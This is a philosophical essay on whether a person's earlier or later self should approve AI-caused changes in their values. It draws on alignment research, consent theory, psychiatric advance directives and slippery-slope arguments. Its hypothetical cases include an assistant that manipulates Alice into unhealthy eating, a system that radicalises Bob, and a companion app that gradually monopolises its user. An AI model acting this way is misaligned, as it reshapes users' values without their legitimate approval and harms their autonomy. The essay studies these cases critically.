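# Approval before or after: testing whether an AI may change a person's values

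## What the tests ask, and what they are tests of

People's values change over a lifetime, partly through the influence of parents, teachers, friends and advertisers. An AI system that talks with someone every day, or chooses what they read and watch, may come to influence their values too. Philosophers and AI researchers want a way to tell acceptable changes of this kind from unacceptable ones, and the person's own approval is the natural test. But a change in values also alters the person who gives or withholds approval, so it matters a good deal whether one asks them before the change or after it.

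*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The developers, however, trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat properly, so it soothes them. In time Alice routinely eats fast food with the assistant's help, and Carroll and colleagues stipulate that she is genuinely content. "Initial Alice" would find this outcome horrifying and see the influence as manipulative, but "final Alice" endorses it.

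Under the *prior-self test*, a value change is acceptable only if the person approved of it beforehand, or would have approved. Alice's change fails this test. Under the *later-self test*, a value change is acceptable if the person approves of it afterward, so Alice's change passes. The *two-time test* requires both approvals, so Alice's change fails. Approving here means endorsing, which is judging that the change, or the act that caused it, was justified. Accepting a change only because it is too late to go back does not count.

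### What counts as a change of values

A value change is a lasting change in what a person cares about for its own sake. People can also change their behavior because of new information, a new plan or a passing state such as hunger. If Alice stops ordering bottled smoothies after reading that they contain as much sugar as cola, she has new information but still aims to stay healthy. If she takes a job with long hours and starts paying for healthy meal deliveries instead of cooking, she has changed her plan. She might also turn down breakfast because she has just eaten.

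In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) separate belief from valuation using the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might persuade them that the site is degraded scrubland when it shelters endangered species, giving them a false belief. Or it might leave the facts alone and press them, without their noticing, into the view that economic needs override environmental protection. This would change how they weigh the forest, and it would be a value change if the new weighting lasted and guided their decisions in other situations. Sharma and colleagues use "values" only for guiding principles that hold across situations, as opposed to preferences, which operate only in particular ones.

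The word "lasting" also matters, because a temporary shift can look much like a value change if it is measured at the right moment. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where one's partner does not want to live. After each dilemma, the participants filled in a questionnaire about their values. For the second dilemma, 150 of them first talked it over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told to support their reasoning and recommend nothing. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text. Immediately afterwards, those who had chatted gave more weight to personal concerns, chiefly self-enhancement, relative to social ones. They differed from the readers by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. After the third dilemma, which involved no AI, the difference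 had nearly disappeared.

The median session lasted under half an hour, so whatever changed had changed back within minutes. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's underlying hierarchy of values, which changes over years, from the priorities active in a given judgement. The line between the two isn't sharp, though, and they also cite an earlier half-hour exercise, aimed directly at people's values, whose effects researchers could still detect four weeks later.

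On this definition, it is not quite clear that Alice's values changed at all. If the assistant soothed her by convincing her that fast food is harmless, she has acquired a false belief, and the remedy is to tell her the truth. The case is harder if she knows the risk and no longer minds it much. Carroll and colleagues deliberately leave this open. Their formal model combines beliefs, moods and preferences into one "cognitive state" because existing methods of learning what people want from their feedback cannot cleanly separate them. The distinction still matters for what an assistant should do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that an assistant can deal with ignorance, at least in part, by aiming at what the user would want if well informed. That gives no guidance when the informed preferences themselves change.

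### Why "better off by their own values" stops working

The usual test of influence is whether it leaves people better off in their own judgment. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made this the standard for nudges, which steer people by changing how options appear, without removing any. They consider a nudge legitimate if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". The blog post *Nudging for Changing Selves* explains that this standard seems modest because such nudges try to affect how people pursue their ends without changing the ends themselves. For example, a canteen that puts salad at eye level helps people who already want to eat healthily, but doesn't try to make anyone want to.

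When the influence changes a person's ends, "themselves" could mean the person before the change or the person after it. Alice is worse off by her initial values but fine by her final ones, and even complete knowledge of both Alices would leave two answers. *Nudging for changing selves* (2023) takes up a version of this problem that L. A. Paul and Sunstein raised in 2019. Some nudges lead to a *transformative experience*, which changes a person's values and which they cannot fully imagine beforehand. In those cases, the person judges the nudge legitimate afterwards only because their values have changed. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* when no single course of action by the AI is best according to every set of values the person might come to hold. The ambiguity remains even though their analysis assumes complete knowledge of those values at every stage.

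Siding with initial Alice seems to need a defence just as siding with final Alice does, so it should not be treated as the neutral default. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that an assistant that learns only from a user's past preferences gives no weight to the user's future selves and may block the experiences through which people grow. In that paper's model, stronger anchoring to historical preferences consistently lowered the population's overall utility, though it is debatable how far results from a simulated population apply to Alice.

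### Four possible results

| Earlier self approves | Later self approves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A user asks a chatbot to help them care less about status at work. A year later they do care less, and they are glad of it. |
| Yes | No | Derek's great ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant motivates him to become one, and he finds he is averse to the life. |
| No | Yes | Diana does not want her AI trainer to nudge her off the couch. After some months of nudging she cares about being fit and wants the nudges to go on. |
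| No | No | A video feed serves ever shorter and faster clips. A keen reader loses interest in long books, and is dismayed on noticing. |

Derek and Diana come from Carroll and colleagues, who adapted Derek from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, Diana's change happens within a single bout of tiredness, and they concede that it may not be a true change of preference. A change spread over months is a better example. The feed comes from *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which describes it as a possible result of a system optimising for immediate enjoyment. The reader's dismay is not in that paper, and many users would never notice anything.

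That last possibility exposes a weakness in the table, where "no" covers both people who refuse and people who never had a view. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit community of people in relationships with AI companions. It found that the attachment often grew unintentionally out of practical use, and that many members reported a net benefit to their lives. This is about as close to a real "no, then yes" as we are likely to find, but most of these people had presumably never rejected the idea of loving a chatbot, because it had never come up. The sample also leans towards approval because it consists of popular posts in a self-selected, deliberately supportive group. In addition, the figures on benefit and harm come from AI classifiers that agreed only moderately with a second model.

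### What "approves" can mean

Whether the earlier Derek "approved" also depends on what he was approving: the new values, the act of bringing them about, or the method. Before he became a poet, he would have welcomed the push, but hardly the aversion to poetry that came with it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) draws part of this distinction by separating *meta-preferences*, about what one's preferences are or will be, from *preference-change preferences*, about how they form. A change can easily satisfy one kind and not the other. For example, a man can be glad that he stopped eating meat but furious to learn that his recipe app had been hiding the meat dishes.

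*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) adds that people generally like self-development, where they change through knowledge or experience they sought out, whereas manipulation happens without the person's permission. On this account, someone who knows about the influence and how it works can still be manipulated, because disclosing a method to a person does not mean that they approve of it.

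Approval can also be actual, predicted or hypothetical. Actual approval is what a person says or clicks. Predicted approval is somebody's forecast of it, and the developers of Alice's assistant could have forecast final Alice's satisfaction quite correctly. Hypothetical approval is what the person would say under better conditions, for instance if they knew more and were calm. Nobody can observe this last kind, though it sounds the most respectable. Carroll and colleagues review several proposals for it, from the "ideal observer" of mid-century ethics, who has to be omniscient, to Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. They doubt that any real person could reach such a state. So someone else has to work out what the person would say, and is likely to bring in some of their own values.

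Actual approval depends heavily on what the person knows when giving it. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations contained severe cases. In a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback, exchanges with moderate or severe potential for distortion received thumbs-up ratings at a rate above the baseline. Yet some users who had sent messages the AI drafted for them later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". These findings do not follow the same people over time, and the regrets mostly concern actions that betrayed a user's values, so they are only indirect evidence about value change. Still, a rating that someone gives while reading a draft is a poor guide to what they will think once they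 have seen how the message is received. Similarly, Rahman and colleagues found that participants' ratings of the chatbots did not predict whose priorities had shifted. The participants did not know until the end that the study was about shifts in priorities, so their ratings did not express approval of the shift.

Alice's verdict depends on these choices. If we ask final Alice whether she is happy with what she now cares about, she says yes, so the change passes the later-self test. If we then tell her that the assistant played down her health because its training rewarded whatever left her satisfied, and ask about that method, she might well answer that nobody should have treated her that way, even though she goes on enjoying her burgers. The change would then fail the same test. The prior-self test varies too. Initial Alice could gladly agree to let the assistant ease her anxiety about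 food, since the anxiety is unpleasant, but she refuses if we tell her where the easing leads.

### Legitimate and good

Even a perfectly specified approval might be evidence that a value change was *legitimate* or that the new values are better. A change is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whether or not it improved the person's values.

Carroll and colleagues compare Diana's case with Bob's. Bob does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. It shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he wants more. Like Diana, he disapproves before the change and approves after it, and the two cases are mathematically identical in the formal model. Yet one is inclined to want the system to leave Bob alone and the trainer to nudge Diana, though perhaps less firmly in Diana's case, since she may be right not to want the bother. Carroll and colleagues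 conclude that one may not be able to identify the correct behaviour from the structure of the preferences alone. They accept that one could call the description incomplete and insist on adding whatever is missing, but they think it would be very hard in practice to elicit everything relevant from people.

What is missing could be either of two things, since Bob and Diana differ both in where they end up and in how they got there. Suppose the trainer had got Diana moving by inventing a warning about her heart. She would end up just as fit, and just as keen on being fit, as in the original story. Her values would be better, but many people who were happy with the nudges would object to the lie. Other changes look legitimate but regrettable, as when someone reads widely, argues with friends for years, is never deceived, and comes to care about little except money.

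*The Value Change Problem (sequence)* says that AI designers should build systems that neither cause value change illegitimately nor prevent legitimate value change. One possible criterion for an acceptable method is self-determination, meaning how far the person steered the change and could have stopped it.

An earlier self's approval is rather like consent. Someone can give it with no idea whether the new values will be better, so it bears mainly on whether the change was legitimate. A later self's approval is closer to a report on whether the change turned out well, but it is only as reliable as that person's judgement, which in Alice's case the assistant has spent months adjusting.

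## Approval before the change

Alice had told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. In effect, she told it to obey her earlier self over her later self. The prior-self test makes this a general rule, and how much the rule forbids depends on what counts as approval.

### Three strengths of prior approval

The strictest version requires the person to have asked for the change. The user who asks for help caring less about status at work meets this requirement, and others have little to interpret. But people seldom set out to acquire the values they end up with. A student might volunteer at a hospice to improve her CV and come to care deeply about the dying. She never asked for that change, but it would be odd to blame the hospice for it.

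A looser version accepts a general permission that covers the change. Someone might tell an assistant to challenge his political opinions whenever it has a good argument, without knowing which ones will change. If he cares more about animals a year later, he has little reason to complain that he wasn't asked. But it can be hard to decide what a permission covers. Permission to challenge his politics may or may not include his religion, and "help me become a better person" could cover almost anything the assistant's developers consider an improvement.

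The loosest version requires only that the person would have approved if someone had told them about the change. Unlike the others, it covers people who never thought about the matter, such as those who drifted into relationships with chatbots they had been using for practical tasks. It is also the easiest to abuse, because whoever wants to influence the person can decide what that person would have said. Guessing a user's answer is a poor substitute for asking when the assistant could have asked.

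### Why ask the earlier self

The main argument for the test has four premises:

1. People have authority over their own lives, which includes a say in what they will come to care about.
2. When someone is about to influence a person, that authority lies with the person as they are at that moment.
3. A person's approval is evidence in favour of an influence only so far as the influence did not itself produce the approval.
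4. An influence cannot produce a verdict that the person gave before it began, though it may well produce one that they give afterwards.

If these premises hold, the earlier self is entitled to decide and is the only one whose approval we can take at face value. The last premise is little more than the claim that causes come before their effects. The third is also plausible, for the same reason that we learn little from a bribed judge's verdict even when it is correct.

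The premise about who holds the authority is more contentious. In *Fickle Consent*, Dougherty discusses Alfred, who has long wanted an earring and has asked a friend to pierce his ear. On the morning of the appointment, he loses his nerve. The friend knows that Alfred always does this and will say afterwards that the piercing would have been fine, but the friend still must not go ahead. Dougherty points out that Alfred's autonomy doesn't explain why, because the decision he made last week is as much his own as the one he makes today, and obeying either would let him govern himself. Dougherty thinks present dissent wins because a rule that gives it priority best serves people's interests, not because the present self has a deeper claim to the person's life.

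This helps the prior-self test only up to a point. Suppose Diana tells her trainer in January that she does not want to be nudged. At that point she is both the present self and the earlier one, and the trainer should leave her alone. But if it nudges her anyway, and by April she has begun to enjoy running, her present self is already partly changed. By the ordinary norms of consent, what she says in April still outranks what she said in January. Those norms support asking before each act of influence, but they don't give the original self a permanent veto. Such a veto would have to be justified by the fact that her January answer was the last one the nudging had not influenced.

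### Directives that bind a later self

In psychiatry, a person's earlier self can have something close to a veto. In a *self-binding directive*, a person who is well asks clinicians to admit or treat them in a future episode of illness even if they refuse at the time. These directives are also called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas once he heard the Sirens. Like the prior-self test, they give the earlier self the final decision, but they authorise other people to resist a later self, whereas the test is about authorising the change that produces one.

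*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) notes that the Netherlands has had legal provisions for such directives since 2008. In England and Wales they have no statutory backing, so clinicians should consider a directive but need not follow it.

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey of people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Of the 932 respondents who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77% thought the directives were a good idea, 10% thought they were a bad idea, and nearly all the rest were undecided. The response rate was under 6%. The question began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", which may have tilted the answers. Those who gave reasons were mostly white British, female and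 well educated. The survey shows that hundreds of people with the illness want this kind of power over themselves, but it doesn't establish what share of all patients would agree.

Of the 463 supporters who gave usable explanations, 89% said that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Gergel and colleagues found that most respondents, supporters and opponents alike, seemed to assume that a directive applies only once illness has impaired the ability to decide about treatment. So the supporters favored the earlier decision because they distrusted their later judgment, not simply because it came first. Some scholars defend the directives differently, arguing that a person's long-term values should prevail over those they hold during an episode.

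Not everyone accepts that reason. Of the 65 people who explained why they rejected the directives, 26 said their thinking is still valid when they are unwell. One described mania as a happy and productive state that moved life forward, and did not expect to convince any psychiatrist of this. King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self-binding directives* (2023) summarises a review of 50 papers. Of these, 76% argued that the directives promote patients' autonomy and 52% raised the worry that they reduce it, so many evidently did both.

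In *Ulysses looks back*, Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first case report of someone using a self-binding document. "Jessica", a woman in her fifties with bipolar disorder, completed hers in August 2021. She wrote that she needs to be in hospital when she is "psychotically manic", and told the researchers that professionals should then follow the plan she made when well. As she became manic the following year, she at first endorsed the document, then rejected it, saying she had written it while depressed. Clinicians detained her under the Mental Health Act. Interviewed almost a year later, after she had recovered, she stood by what she had written and wanted to keep the self-binding part.

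The case shows that an earlier self's instructions can work, though here they barely did. At least 13 professionals dealt with Jessica on the way to hospital, and only two used the document in planning her treatment. It is also a single case, and Jessica was keen to have her story published. More importantly for the test, she approved both before and after, and dissented only during a temporary state in between. Alice is calm and can reason perfectly well, and because her new outlook is lasting, she will not later recover and approve of having been overruled.

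A variant of the Ulysses story comes closer to her situation. In Dougherty's account, the philosopher Andy Egan imagined "Subtle Sirens", whose song leaves its hearers sane but makes them want, above all, to go on listening. Ulysses has told his men to keep him tied up, but now he calmly and rationally asks them to let him go. Dougherty thinks that if they refuse, they are effectively kidnapping him. When Egan's case came up at a philosophy conference, however, the audience voted 27 to 10 that the crew may keep him bound. A show of hands among philosophers is weak evidence, and Ulysses's change is temporary, which makes it easier to side with the man who wanted to go home to his wife and son. Still, the vote suggests that many people would follow the earlier self's wishes even when the later self is just as rational, perhaps because the change came from something as alien as the song.

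Sun (2025), by contrast, doubts in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?* that prior consent can bind even a terrified person. In the paper's central case, which really happened, a woman about to leap into a canyon on a rope swing had told her boyfriend earlier that day to push her if she couldn't jump. On the edge she begged him not to, but he pushed her, and afterwards she was glad. Sun argues that he still wronged her. Touching someone's body without consent is a serious wrong, while holding back after they have consented is not, so the standard should be high for giving consent and low for withdrawing it.

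If the same asymmetry holds for influence over values, an earlier "no" counts for more than an earlier "yes". A shy man who agreed in January to let an assistant coach him out of his shyness could end the coaching in March just by saying so, even if he was flustered when he said it. But Sun restricts the argument to high-stakes consent about the body, and part of it rests on the special importance of bodily integrity. A conversation doesn't touch anyone's body, so extending the argument to values would need a separate justification.

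### Is the earlier self a good judge?

A man who despises his foreign neighbours would refuse any influence that might lead him to like them. Under the prior-self test his refusal stands, which protects a prejudice that harms others more than it harms him. Giving him more information may not help, since he may know the facts and still dislike his neighbours.

A defender of the test can reply that its purpose is to establish whether a change is legitimate, not whether it is an improvement. The neighbours of a man with objectionable views may still argue with him and invite him to dinner. If he has agreed to hear arguments, he has given general permission for changes that result from them. The test forbids an assistant to change his values without his knowledge, and many people who deplore his views would want that forbidden. A drawback of this reply is that some people will never agree to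 listen.

A harder objection to answer is that someone may have already manipulated the earlier self. Asking first guarantees only that the influence being judged did not produce the verdict. If a user has talked to the same assistant for five years, she may agree readily to the next change because of its past influence. One could consult the views she held before she first used it, but those may no longer represent her well, and people who grow up with such systems may have no earlier adult views to consult.

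Directives face the same difficulty. One respondent in the survey by Gergel and colleagues wondered how anyone would know that the writer was of fit mind, or that nobody had befriended them for money. Jessica's clinicians checked her state of mind and postponed a drafting meeting when her mood was so low that she had trouble imagining recovery. The final document contained a psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity to make decisions and her own note that her thinking had cleared, so there was evidence against her later claim that she had written it while depressed. Someone independent of an AI company could make similar checks before a user agreed to a large change. But the test would then rely partly on a standard of sound judgement that doesn't come from the user's approval.

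### Changes that nobody can imagine beforehand

Even a well-informed and unprejudiced person may be unable to judge a transformative experience in advance. Someone deciding whether to become a parent can learn a great deal about how a child will affect their sleep and money, but not what it will be like to love that child, and the love will change what they care about. Sunstein and Paul (2024) argue in *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony* that the "as judged by themselves" standard yields no unique answer for decisions like this, because people might be happy either way. They allow that measures of welfare might settle the question, despite serious doubts about whether the two lives can be compared on one scale.

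The fact that a woman would be equally content with or without children doesn't justify letting someone else choose for her. It seems a good reason to leave the choice to her. She can also approve of a change without being able to picture the result, as prospective parents often do, because she is agreeing to take a chance on it.

The psychiatric example offers less support here than one might expect. Jessica had lived with her illness for decades and had been in hospital four times before she joined the project, so she knew roughly what she was deciding about. A user about to spend a year with an AI companion for the first time lacks that knowledge. Sun argues that irrevocable consent can never be sufficiently informed, and adds that people in a calm state tend to underestimate how much pain, fear and anxiety will matter to them. One could therefore require that people be able to withdraw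 their approval of a change they cannot imagine. This is sensible, but it protects them only while they still want to withdraw, and the change may remove that wish.

### The end of history illusion

The earlier self may also refuse a change because it expects to stay the same if left alone. In *The end of history illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed over the past decade, or how much they would change over the next. They then compared each age group's predictions with the recollections of people ten years older. At every age, people remembered a good deal of change but expected relatively little. If this is right, an earlier self who says "I don't want to become someone else" will probably change more than it expects even if it refuses.

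The finding is well known but disputed. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on memories of past selves and lacked data on how much people had actually changed. People may remember more change than took place. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg said an analytic mistake "kills a big chunk" of the paper, and *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013), a post on a statistics blog, judged his criticisms valid.

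People's predictions of their own future values are easy to misread. A woman might think she is equally likely to become more religious or less so. Her best single guess of how religious she will be in ten years is then "about as religious as now", even though she expects to change. If researchers subtract her present score from that guess, she will appear to expect no change.

Following the same people over time is one way to avoid the problem with memory. Harris and Busseri (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, defended a study in which American adults predicted how satisfied they would be with their lives in ten years, then rated their satisfaction nine years later. Most were either accurate or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) stood by their result. Harris and Busseri report that Quoidbach and his colleagues attributed the disagreement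 to a focus on average trends, which can hide changes in individuals. The nine-year study also measured satisfaction with life, which is not a value. A person can be as satisfied at fifty as at forty while caring about different things, so the study does not show that people predict their future values well.

If people do underestimate the change to come, the remedy is to ask a user whether she prefers this change to the *no-AI baseline*, rather than whether she wants her values to change. The baseline is how her values would probably develop if the AI did nothing. She may still say no, and may have good reason to. Most people expect their children, friends and jobs to change them over ten years, and they can accept that while objecting to the same amount of change from a company's chatbot.

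### When informing the earlier self changes it

Each of these replies requires the earlier self to know more, which creates a new problem. To judge whether she wants to become devout, a woman has to understand what devout people see in their faith, and facts about church attendance aren't enough for that. But a description good enough to convey the appeal might make her start to feel it, and then the person giving the verdict is no longer quite the earlier self. The problem is worst when the assistant that proposes the change also explains it, since its explanation already influences her.

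The two halves of the argument for asking first therefore conflict, because authority seems to require an informed decision and independence requires one that the influence has not affected. The problem is worst for the loosest version of the test, because there is no fact about what she "would have said if fully told" until someone specifies who tells her, in what words and for how long. Different specifications might produce different answers.

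Not every effect of information is suspect. If an accurate account of religious life, including its costs, leaves her wanting it, most people would see nothing wrong with that. The important questions are whether the account was accurate and balanced, and whether she asked for it. To help keep informing separate from persuading, she can also talk to people who took up the faith and others who left it, and she can wait before deciding. A decision made a week after the conversation would be less likely to reflect a temporary shift like the one Rahman and colleagues measured.

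The project that produced Jessica's directive worked somewhat like this. An independent facilitator helped her with the first draft, a psychiatrist and a relative joined her later, and the process took several weeks. She valued the chance to think the choices through and discuss them with friends and family. Across the pilot, each document took fairly little staff time, on average 38 minutes with a facilitator and 78 minutes in a meeting with a clinician. The difficulty remains for changes whose appeal a person can grasp only by starting to feel it. In those cases, an earlier self can at most approve the method and the conditions for stopping, and leave the content blank.

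### Approval one step at a time

A person could approve many small changes to their values instead of one enormous change. They would then never have to imagine who they will be in ten years. A thought experiment in Scott Alexander's essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* shows how this can go wrong.

Someone offers Gandhi, the pacifist, a million dollars to take a pill that would make him an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die. The person then offers him the same sum for a pill that would reduce his reluctance to murder by 1%. He accepts because he still wouldn't kill anybody with 99% of his reluctance, and the money could save lives through charity. The person then offers him a second pill on the same terms, and then a third.

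Suppose each pill makes Gandhi one percentage point less reluctant, and at every level he would accept losing up to five more points, but no more than that. The original Gandhi, at 100%, would accept any level down to 95%. After five pills, the man deciding about the sixth is 95%-Gandhi, who would accept any level down to 90%. One point is always within his limit, so he takes every pill. After a hundred pills, he has a hundred million dollars and no reluctance left.

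Each pill passes the prior-self test because Gandhi approved of it just before taking it, but the whole course fails because the original Gandhi would have rejected anything beyond the fifth pill. This can happen because the first self may accept the second, and the second may accept the third, even though the first would reject the third. Anyone who uses the test must therefore specify how long a period of influence counts as one change.

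In a version without pills, a companion app asks its user once a month whether it may be slightly more possessive of his time. He likes the attention and agrees each time. Three years later he has no free evenings and doesn't miss them, though he would have been appalled at the prospect when he installed the app. He genuinely consented to every change before it happened. Asking once a year instead would only delay the result.

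If Gandhi foresees all this, he can treat the first pill as a decision about the whole series and refuse it. But then he turns down a million dollars to avoid a change that would hardly show in his behaviour, which Alexander also finds odd. Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to set a limit in advance by swearing, before he takes any pills, to take five and stop. If Gandhi doubts that he will keep the oath, he gives his most valuable possessions to a friend and tells the friend to destroy them if he ever takes a sixth pill. Alexander calls such a limit a *Schelling fence*. He uses "Schelling point" to mean an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line.

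The limit works only if the later self can't move it. 95%-Gandhi would gladly set a new limit at 90%, by the same reasoning the original Gandhi used, so the friend has to ignore him. The friend is in the same position as Jessica's clinicians, except that 95%-Gandhi is sane. Dougherty holds that people can take back consent but can't release themselves from a promise at will, and he treats binding contracts as an exception to the rule that present dissent prevails. If Gandhi merely gave his friend permission to destroy his things, he could withdraw it, so he would do better to sign a contract.

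Two difficulties remain even then. First, Gandhi's reluctance is given as a percentage, but the user of the companion app can't tell when he is at 95%. His limit would have to be something he can observe, such as keeping three evenings a week for friends. Second, a limit blocks good changes as well as bad ones. The man who despises his neighbours would set a very strict limit, and an AI that enforced it for the rest of his life would lock him into his prejudice.

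### Choosing whom to trust tomorrow

A proposal from AI alignment research deliberately uses step-by-step approval and sets no limit in advance. It aims to let people direct a powerful AI towards futures they don't yet understand well enough to judge. A person today can probably say which of several possible tomorrows she would prefer for herself, and whose judgement she would trust after that, even if she has no idea whether a strange society a thousand years from now is a good one.

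So the AI asks her only about the next day. She looks at what each of the AI's options would lead to over 24 hours and picks the person she would most like to hand the decision to. Normally this is some version of herself a day older, because she trusts people very similar to her. She could choose somebody else if, say, she were about to die or thought another person wiser. That person then chooses a successor in the same way, and so on through many rounds. If all goes well, each person in the chain is a little wiser than the last, and eventually one of them understands enough to evaluate the distant future. The AI uses that evaluation to guide what it does now. Through this chain, the first person has a say about things she could not have understood.

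This resembles the pills, since in both cases each self approves only the next. But Gandhi takes each pill for the money, knowing that it makes him slightly worse by his own standards. Nobody is paying her to change; she is asked whose judgement she trusts, and she can turn down every candidate who looks worse than she is. She also compares the possible tomorrows before any of them happens. If the AI instead waited and asked tomorrow's self how the day had gone, it would have a reason to favour days on which someone had talked her into being pleased.

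This makes drift less likely without ruling it out. If each self trusts anyone nearly like her, a thousand small steps could still end with someone the first self would find repellent. The proposal's supporters also find the process a little frightening, but they answer that it is no worse than the present situation, in which people use their own faculties to steer through the coming year and then rely on whoever they have become to steer through the next. That comparison is fair for ordinary life, but it is less comforting once a system that predicts people very well is among the things influencing them.

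Whether the scheme works therefore depends a good deal on what the person can know about manipulation. It assumes that the AI will truthfully answer questions about concrete events she can understand, such as whom she would talk to tomorrow and whether she would be safe. It doesn't assume that the AI can tell her whether a particular conversation is manipulative, and its supporters don't expect her to spot manipulation as it happens. Instead, they propose that she decide beforehand on something like a list of approved influences, such as a normal day with her family and her usual books, and avoid the rest until she has grown wise enough to consider them.

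This protects her only if every harmful influence arrives by a route she left off the list. That is plausible for an odd new device or a persuasive stranger, but much less so for her friends. Everybody's list includes friends, because people's views develop largely through other people, and those people compete for attention and status. If one of her friends has an AI adviser that helps him win arguments, he influences her over dinner, on a day that looked normal when she approved it the evening before.

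## Approval after the change

A woman who became devout two years ago knows from her own experience what devout people see in their faith. Under the later-self test, her verdict now determines whether the change was permissible, even if she would have refused it beforehand.

Her main advantage over her earlier self is that she knows what the new life is like. She couldn't have learned from any description how prayer would feel on a dull weekday, or which friends would stop calling. But although she remembers being secular at thirty, she can't compare her present life with the secular one she would otherwise have had at thirty-two.

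The person also has to live with the result of the change. Suppose Diana's trainer has nudged her into caring about fitness against her wishes, and someone proposes undoing the change out of respect for the objection she made in January. Diana would lose something she now cares about, and she no longer holds that objection. This is a good reason not to reverse a change that the person approves of, but a much weaker reason to think the trainer was entitled to make it.

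The later self may also have outgrown a mistake. If the man who despised his foreign neighbours now likes them and is ashamed of how he used to talk, it seems perverse to call the change unacceptable because his bigoted earlier self would have objected. But people who have swapped one error for another can feel just as strongly that they have grown. Bob, whom an AI system turned into a conspiracy theorist, may believe that he used to be deceived and now knows the truth.

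Anyone deciding whether to influence a person also has to act on a prediction of that person's later approval, because they can't have the approval itself yet. Since the 1970s, philosophers have argued about whether such a prediction can justify interfering with someone for their own good.

### Consent that comes later

Gerald Dworkin (1972), in *Paternalism*, defined paternalism roughly as interfering with someone's liberty for reasons that concern only that person's welfare, happiness, needs, interests or values. Parents constantly do this to their children, and Dworkin suggested that they are wagering that the child will later recognise the wisdom of the restriction. He called this "future-oriented consent", because it depends on what the child will come to welcome rather than what the child welcomes now. For example, a boy who screams at the dentist's may be grateful at thirty that his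 mother took him.

Dworkin confined the idea to parents and did not develop it. Carter extended it to adults in *Justifying Paternalism* (1977). On her account, people have a right against interference, which they can give up by consenting before or after the interference. Later consent can be explicit, but it is enough if the person is disposed to consent when asked or given a relevant piece of information. In her master's thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), she had already ruled out later consent as a justification if someone obtained it by "warping" the person's preferences, or if it rests on missing information or a logical error.

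The clause about dispositions covers people who are never asked whether they approve. It also shifts the theory from actual towards hypothetical approval, with all the difficulties that brings. The exception for warped preferences is at least as important, because without it the theory would let anyone interfere with a person if they could change that person's mind about the interference.

Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, rejects appeals to later consent. He reasons that people keep a right they can give up until they actually give it up. They have not done so at the time of the interference, so it violates their right, and he finds it "surpassingly mysterious" how anything they say later could alter that. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, agrees and borrows an example from the philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff. If a thief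 takes a woman's bicycle and she later approves, he still stole it, because her approval can't turn a theft into a loan. Gunderson adds that a right to refuse would protect people very little if everyone had to wait and see whether they waived it afterwards. In his view, what people give afterwards is closer to forgiveness or approval than to consent.

A supporter of the later-self test could accept all this, since the test requires later approval but doesn't treat it as retroactive permission. But then the supporter must explain why later approval makes a change acceptable. Even if someone completely forgives the thief who took their bicycle, most people would still say the thief shouldn't have taken it.

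### Are the objections fair to later consent?

Most philosophers had rejected the idea that later consent can make an act permissible when Chwang (2009) defended it in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*. He argued that every serious objection to later consent applies equally to prior consent. Everyone agrees that prior consent can make an act permissible, so an objection that would also rule out prior consent must be mistaken.

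Chwang first separates consent from gladness. Suppose a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. On learning about the scorpion, the owner can be glad the bag was thrown and still demand payment for the ruined contents. A person can also consent to dinner at a friend's favourite restaurant while wanting to eat somewhere else. Chwang thinks the attitude behind consent is *not minding*, which involves giving up any claim to compensation. People can stop minding something after it happens as easily as they can decide beforehand that they don't mind it, so he sees nothing mysterious about consent given afterwards.

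This is a reasonable answer to Van De Veer, but it makes the argument less useful for judging value changes, because not minding is weaker than endorsing. A man who learns that his news app has made him more nationalistic might have no wish to complain without judging that the app's influence was justified. Being glad of the outcome isn't endorsement either, as the owner of the bag shows.

The parity argument works best against the objection about chance. Van De Veer pointed out that lightning might kill the person before they consent, so whether the interference was right would depend on chance. Chwang replies that we can judge acts either by the actual facts or by what the agent could reasonably expect, as long as we are consistent. If we judge by the facts, chance can also undermine prior consent, because someone might trick a surgeon into believing that a patient who refused an operation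 had agreed to it. If we judge by reasonable expectations, the deceived surgeon did nothing wrong, and neither did the person who interfered with excellent grounds to expect later consent before the lightning struck.

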